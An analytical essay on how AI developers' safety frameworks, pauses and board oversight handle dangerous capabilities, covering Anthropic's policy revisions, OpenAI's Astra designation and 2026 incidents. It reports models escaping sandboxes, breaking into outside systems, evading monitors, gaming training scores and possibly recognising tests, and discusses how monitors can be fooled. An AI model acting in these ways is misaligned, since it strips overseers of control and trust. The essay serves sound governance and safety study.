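A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

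This was much closer to a clinical stopping rule than OpenAI's clause was, because it specified capabilities, a testing schedule and a required action. Anthropic then revised it several times, and the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists most of the reasons.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often rather than well. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic argued, correctly, that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. But everyone can see when a model fails a fixed test, while a company can nearly always add another argument to its case.

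In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for the third level, known as ASL-3, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule this out.

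### Why Anthropic dropped it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explains the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

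Anthropic had other reasons too. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) summarises its complaint that when models came close to thresholds, nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. TuttoTech also reports that the American government was more interested in competition than in regulation, which made a national law unlikely in the short term. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

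The argument about competitors has the same form as the earlier calculation about a rival who may build first. It can be correct, but every developer can use it. If each company drops its pledge because the others have none, they all end up without one, even though each might have kept a pledge that the others shared.

The argument about measurement is a less convincing reason to remove the required action. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a line, a cautious company can assume that it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But as models improve, almost none of them will be clearly below the line, so this rule might stop nearly everything. A company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a real crossing, a choice that trial designers make publicly and in numbers.

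Version 3.0 does keep some conditions for delay, which apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

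Neither condition is likely to hold often. Bostrom estimated that any lead would be a few months, and the second condition fails if even one competitor is careless. The policy does not require any delay in the case that worried Anthropic most, when a careless rival is close behind.

Anthropic did add some things Dai had wanted in 2011. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also review departures from its earlier safeguards and some decisions it made between reports. These reports could help with both of Dai's fears. But if the analysis always concludes that Anthropic should continue, it gives much less protection than a rule that can require the company to stop.

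Critics mostly worried about the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had gone back on its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Karnofsky, who had once asked the Singularity Institute for clear metrics, was working at Anthropic by then and contributed to the change.

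In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought everything depended on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He also relayed two other objections. Peter Wildeford argued that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed. A critic called aysja saw another sign of failure in the company's doubts about whether it could measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

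These critics are right that people had relied on the pledge. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and they can't get those years back. But a company that has privately decided not to keep a promise does less harm by admitting it than by waiting until somebody needs the promise kept.

Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards committing to pause. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where the policy did not require this, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, though this AI-written Swedish news summary is a weak source. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) then reported that Amodei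 had announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause shows that a company can stop after giving up a rule that would have made it stop, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) described itself as a "living document" and rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The version in force, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical. A critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people think about how far a model was from danger, even though they triggered no action. OpenAI (May 2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document for its legal duties.

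The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order deeper studies, such as attacks by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and any studies using "holistic judgment", so a test score alone isn't decisive.

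A model at the High level needs strong enough safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and under the framework OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The advisory group makes recommendations but cannot block the decision. A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

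| Rule | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help | OpenAI | No procedure given |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | A model is too capable for the safeguards in place | Do not train or deploy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting an outside trust |
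| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Delay until the safeguards are good enough | The same two people; the board and trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to go ahead | Board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (2025) | Critical capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive or delegate, after advice |

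In every row, the company with the most to lose from stopping decides whether the trigger has gone off.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The first real test of OpenAI's highest level, Critical, came on the night of 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

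A model can reach this threshold in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements and halted any Astra work that did not yet meet them. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new standard, while a significant number of other tasks were still on hold. Safety research was moving to the secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. It had also paused some training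 after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Working with experts, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the host computer, and it had taken full control of an operating system by combining several of its flaws. OpenAI also announced in the post that its safeguards were good enough for release. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the release began on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

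Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard, and it did not, because some training continued. On a lenient reading, the halt begins only when OpenAI decides that a model is Critical, and it ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. OpenAI announced the decision and the safeguards on the same day, so on this reading the halt lasted no time. The framework separately requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and OpenAI did impose some.

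In the framework, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised it for leaving the responses to Critical capabilities unspecified. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI designated and cleared Astra under the old text. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had only stated an expectation, but outsiders had no published Critical standard against which to compare Astra's safeguards.

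Other parts of the process are also hard to check. The framework tells staff to choose, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. *Path to Astra* gives one such measurement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards may catch many of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI did not give the level it had required, so readers can't tell whether Astra comfortably exceeded it or narrowly missed it. None of OpenAI's three posts mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

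OpenAI still deserves some credit. It told the public about its suspicion within a day, acted before it was sure, and accepted delays it described as costly. It could instead have tried to avoid the Critical label by arguing for months about the word "many" in the definition.

### How the rules fail

The definitions contain a lot of words like "many". Anthropic's thresholds refer to AI that can "significantly help" someone make a weapon. Words like these let experts consider things that a number would leave out, but two honest people can look at the same results and disagree about whether to stop.

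OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is more exact, but one of the two ways to reach it can only be confirmed late. A model would have to produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI's models would have made about 15 months of progress at the old speed by the time it could confirm that the threshold had been reached. OpenAI's framework calls this a lagging indicator. The other way, a superhuman research scientist, would give an earlier warning, but the definition doesn't explain how to recognise one.

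Tests can also become too easy for new models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. A perfect score shows that a model can solve the hardest question, but not how much more it can do. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. Developers will have to keep replacing tests like this, and whoever chooses the limit for the next test will already know roughly what the model can do. Developers could reduce this problem by setting the limit before they run the model on the new test.

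Companies sometimes change a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that the existing trend might then simply continue. It wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

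That reasoning makes sense for runaway progress. But if human researchers run short of ideas and AI makes up the whole difference, progress stays steady and the threshold isn't crossed, even though the company now depends on its AI for a large part of its research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage such work, which covers some of this danger. The revision still makes the research threshold harder to reach while the company's models are getting closer to it.

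OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must do this publicly, without meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Writing these conditions down early is better than inventing them under pressure, but they still tie OpenAI's safeguards partly to those of its least careful competitor.

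A measure becomes less reliable once people are trying to do well on it (Goodhart's law). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had put special effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions. The result is very encouraging if Astra learned to respect them in general, but it would get the same score if it had only learned to recognise this kind of test. Outsiders could help distinguish these possibilities by writing tests that the people training the model never see.

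The same problem affects goals for safety work. Anthropic planned to build an internal system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with outsiders' results on its biological weapons safeguards from April to September.

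Karnofsky would probably have liked this metric, which has a date, a comparison and a published result. But Anthropic graded itself, and beating hundreds of hired hunters doesn't show that a hostile government would fail. Companies will also be tempted to pick goals they expect to reach, and Anthropic's policy asks for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable".

### Telling revision from retreat

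A company that never changed its rules would also be failing to re-evaluate its decisions. Nobody in 2023 knew what AI would be able to do in 2026, and a bad threshold can divert effort from more useful work. So a change in a safety framework isn't by itself evidence of bad faith.

Medical researchers also change their plans in the middle of a trial. Statisticians then want to know whether the people proposing the change had seen the results. If they hadn't, they could hardly have chosen the change to help their drug. AI developers can't avoid seeing results, because they follow a model's scores throughout training. They could get some of the same protection by applying a looser rule only to models they haven't begun to train, or by requiring approval from someone with no stake in the release.

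We can also ask what the company has learned. Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six after finding that frequent testing was producing worse tests. That finding was about how to measure danger, so the change looks like ordinary revision. The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to get round a released model's safeguards than to steal the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have argued it long before the week the standard took effect.

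Most of the case for version 3.0 rests on Anthropic's decision not to accept the disadvantages of stopping alone. Anthropic did not claim to have discovered that powerful models were less dangerous than it had thought. The decision is a retreat from the pledge, though a retreat can be right. Anthropic was fairly open about it, writing that it could not commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally.

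OpenAI's rewrite will need the same scrutiny, because the company announced it while a possibly Critical model was already in development. OpenAI could provide a simple check by publishing what the old and new rules would each have required for Astra in August. Anthropic could have done something similar in February by stating whether its old pledge was about to force a pause, but it wrote only that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

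## Stopping work already under way and deciding to resume

Shulman wanted a team that could abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. He called this "halt, melt, and catch fire", a borrowed phrase that plays on a programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer stop working. Yudkowsky had used it in a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, to describe a decision he made in late 2002, after realising that his AI proposals from 1997 would have been deadly if they had been coherent enough to do anything.

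In the essay he tried to explain why he had gone six years without changing his mind. He thought it was mostly because he hadn't wanted to stop saying he was ready to start coding. AGI researchers respected people who had code, or at least a start-up, so anyone who admitted not knowing how to build an AGI lost a lot of status. He also hadn't really felt that his own project could kill everyone. He suspected that other researchers had the same problem, because they could easily imagine a rival finishing first but struggled to imagine their own mistake ending in disaster. He concluded that the only thing that could have saved him was refusing to go on until he knew it was safe.

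On this view, a team needs a good reason to continue, not just the lack of a good reason to stop. Yudkowsky could meet this standard fairly easily in 2002 because he had no AGI program to switch off.

One reader asked how far Yudkowsky had backtracked, and whether he had reconsidered if AI was the best route at all. The reader quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that it wasn't getting enough attention to be funded and computers kept getting faster. So he had at least thought about an alternative, but the Singularity Institute still planned to build a Friendly AI. He had given up a design and kept the goal, much as AI companies did in 2026.

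### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. When this model met restrictions that had stopped earlier models, it often looked for a way round them, and sometimes found one. OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed this. After several incidents, the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately.

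To decide whether to resume, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious problems for several weeks. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the faults it knew about. But it had designed the safeguards around those faults, so the replays are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle new ones. Outsiders learned of the pause only after it was over.

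The next pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each task before letting it resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. The post announcing this on 18 August used the past tense, so the two weeks were probably already over. Neither this post nor the July one names the person or committee that decided to stop.

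OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, saying it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI published encouraging test results for Astra, but the only reason it gave for the restart was that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also wrote that later tests suggested the safeguards already on its products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had the right safeguards in July but had not applied them where they were needed.

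Twenty-three days after the restart, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and made limited contact with the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had written that it expected its teams to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this was one of those alerts, the teams took about five times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed.

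OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own systems to look for more gaps. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, although its scoring system had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. Of the decisions in these pauses, this one comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because OpenAI abandoned the model as well as repairing the systems around it.

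OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had first used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement printed in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company admitted that these agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. It fixed the flaws they had used. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

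That is real evidence, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting results that made it look bad. But "trivially" does not rule out a difficult route, and each new model will be better at finding one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

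OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which means it was counting from the incident on 20 September. However, Condon reported that the wider halt began hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week. The public heard about the restart three weeks after it happened.

### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during tests in an outside organisation's misconfigured environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments to train unreleased models for several weeks.

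It restarted its own cyber tests after moving the riskiest ones to better-isolated systems and building a program that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside tests restarted under new rules, such as checking before each test that the system is sealed. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some risky environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software.

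Anthropic resumed because it thought it could contain the behaviour, although it was still investigating the cause and an independent review by METR was only planned. That is a defensible reason to resume testing in a sealed system, if the seal works, but a weaker reason to resume training, because training can make a model's behaviour worse. Anthropic had shown this by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments where it could cheat to get a high score. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restrictions and attacked other systems.

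Earlier in the year, before these incidents came to light, Anthropic had made better decisions about stopping work. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that it was learning to game its scores. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were creating environments faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it removed more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

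In these cases Anthropic acted on warning signs, and it decided in advance what conditions had to be met before the engineers resumed. But its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Schultze and colleagues found a similar bias towards information that supports carrying on. The security effort also largely missed tests in outside organisations' systems, where the incidents disclosed in July happened.

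The latest pause began in November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety than it had at the time. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. This is a bigger step than the pause in releases that Eadicicco described, because it delays the creation of a more capable model as well as its sale.

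### What the companies did not reconsider

All of these pauses left a good deal of work running.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Internal use | Retraining and testing it | Some weeks before 20 July, with limited access |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | Smaller runs and service to customers | 28 August for the largest run; some small experiments still on hold on 1 September |
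| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 1 October, except for the model it dropped |
| Anthropic, cyber tests | Outside tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Other kinds of test | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, riskier training environments | Their use for several weeks | Training in other environments | Mostly by 31 August |
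| Anthropic, next flagship model | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research | January at the earliest |

New information changed what these companies did, so Dai's second fear hasn't fully come true. But apart from the November delay, each pause in the table came after something had gone wrong. In three cases, models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

The companies also reconsidered how to build their models, but did not publicly reconsider whether to build them. To resume, they had to satisfy themselves that isolation, monitoring or training had improved. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, it said it would release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A company that has already announced it will release a model is hardly still considering whether to abandon it.

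One faulty network control doesn't require a company to rethink an entire project, and repairing it and carrying on may be the right response. But several failures in one summer are evidence about how well the company can predict its models' behaviour. A company that keeps being surprised should become less confident about building something more capable, even if it has repaired every fault.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the August pause meant. The technology news site tbreak quoted Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", and Mowshowitz, who was "very happy to see this" but thought the details and follow-through would matter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety charity Fathom, told Axios that he thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause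 (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have paused partly to keep staff. That wouldn't make the pause less useful, but it would make it harder to predict whether the company would pause again when nobody was threatening to leave.

### Pausing alone or together

The main argument against one organisation stopping on its own is that its rivals will carry on. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made this argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness before building AGI would probably not be the first to build it. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless you knew that your plan led to a good outcome.

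That reply is a good answer to a team that would build an unsafe AI just to beat somebody else's, but it is less convincing against a company that thinks its own AI, though flawed, would be safer than its rival's. In February, Anthropic made roughly that argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

In August, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that "neither is stopping". Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for a company to verify that its models behaved as intended.

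Competition seems a much stronger objection to long pauses than to short ones. OpenAI has said that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, but the pause lasted days or weeks. SmarterX, a marketing site, estimates that openly available models will take 6 to 12 months to match the most powerful ones. That figure is rough and the source is weak, and a leading company's closest rivals may be much closer behind. Still, a company with even a few months' lead could stop for six weeks and expect to stay ahead, but not for the years that Yudkowsky's standard might require.

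In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to SmarterX. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and the company described it as a call for greater coordination. Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which means stopping developers from competing by cutting precautions. It said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate as soon as possible. Anthropic probably included "lawful" because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

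Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed this from Bloomberg and added that getting rivals to agree might be difficult. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so a slowdown might have been less of a sacrifice than usual. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but according to Condon, President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

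In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. He wanted developers to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A law requiring this would make companies re-evaluate while stopping was still fairly easy. In the incidents of 2026, they mostly re-evaluated after a model had misbehaved.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits changing as safety techniques improve. They argued that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They also wrote that society should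 decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Their proposal comes closer than any of the pauses to addressing whether companies should build certain systems at all.

The proposal would be difficult to put into practice. OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published so far, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. A company that suspected its rivals of secretly exceeding them would have the same reason to carry on as it has now.

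### Requiring a safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

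On 28 September, during its second halt of the summer, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the idea into rules.

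This is the closest a large AI company has come to the standard in Yudkowsky's essay. If OpenAI enforced it strictly, staff could stop a training run by showing that the argument for its safety was incomplete, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI had what it called a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September. Business Standard quotes its two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did raise an alert, but that did not stop the run, which continued for hours.

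This incident is evidence both for safety cases and against relying on them too much. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could see which one had failed, and it stopped work as a result. But OpenAI had also accepted the argument when it started the run, and it found the error only after the model misbehaved. Dai had feared this kind of hidden error in a proof of safety.

Safety cases can also make several weak protections look stronger than they are. Suppose a model gets past the network controls in one run out of 100, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in only one run out of 1,000. But a model clever enough to get past the controls may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of these escapes, one goes unnoticed in every 200 runs. This isn't a remote possibility, since one weakness that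 METR and Redwood Research found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

By November, OpenAI required an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent and could stop such a task within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The faster shutdown should prevent another delay of two and a half hours between deciding to stop a task and stopping it, but it doesn't make the decision easier.

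A safety case for a training run would also not address Dai's larger question unless somebody added it. Its writers could show that the run is well contained without considering whether the finished model is worth the danger, or what finding would lead the company to give up the project. They also work for the company that wants to train the model, so it matters a great deal who reads their argument and whether that person can refuse to approve it.

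## Board oversight

A company's board of directors normally has the final say, including over who approves its safety cases, because it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. A board could therefore force the re-evaluation Dai wanted even if every manager preferred to carry on.

A board would need five things to make sure an organisation re-evaluates its decisions. It needs timely information, so that it hears of a problem while stopping would still help. It needs enough expertise to argue with the people who build the AI. It needs independent directors, who have no job at the organisation and no material financial interest in it. It needs the legal power to stop work or replace the chief executive. It must also be able to survive using that power, because a board that staff and investors can drive out within a week has little power in practice, whatever the organisation's founding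 documents allow.

### The Singularity Institute's five directors

The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan included a goal of having five independent directors, as one of nine steps towards meeting the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates American charities. Muehlhauser dropped the goal for the time being because he thought a smaller board runs more efficiently. He had heard too many "nightmare stories" about trying to get things done with a large one.

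Muehlhauser's point about large boards is fair, but five people can still settle most things in an evening. His point also applies only to size, and the goal covered independence too. The institute could have kept a board of three and made all three members independent.

A larger board is also more likely to notice a mistake. Suppose each independent director has a 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a plan, and they judge separately. At least one director would catch it 51% of the time on a board of two, and 83% of the time on a board of five. This advantage disappears if they all rely on the same report from the managers and the report leaves the flaw out, so a small board with good information could catch more mistakes than a large, badly informed one.

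Efficiency matters less when a board is deciding whether to start building an AGI than when a charity wants to rent a conference hall, because a month's delay is minor compared with the harms on Dai's list. The institute could have left ordinary business to its managers and kept a few major decisions for a bigger board.

Dropping the goal probably did no harm in 2012, when the institute had no AGI project to stop. The institute would also have struggled to find five people who understood Friendly AI research and had no attachment to the institute. But Muehlhauser didn't say what would make the institute return to the goal, and starting to build an AI would have been an obvious condition. The institute did improve the information available to its board. Staff began keeping work logs, which the plan had said the board should be able to read, and the institute published policies on whistleblowing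 and conflicts of interest.

### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. The directors had no duty to make money for investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. The board had the formal power to stop any project and dismiss anyone.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them.

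On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They explained little publicly beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure on OpenAI's board from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares. Investors then valued the company at more than $80 billion. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

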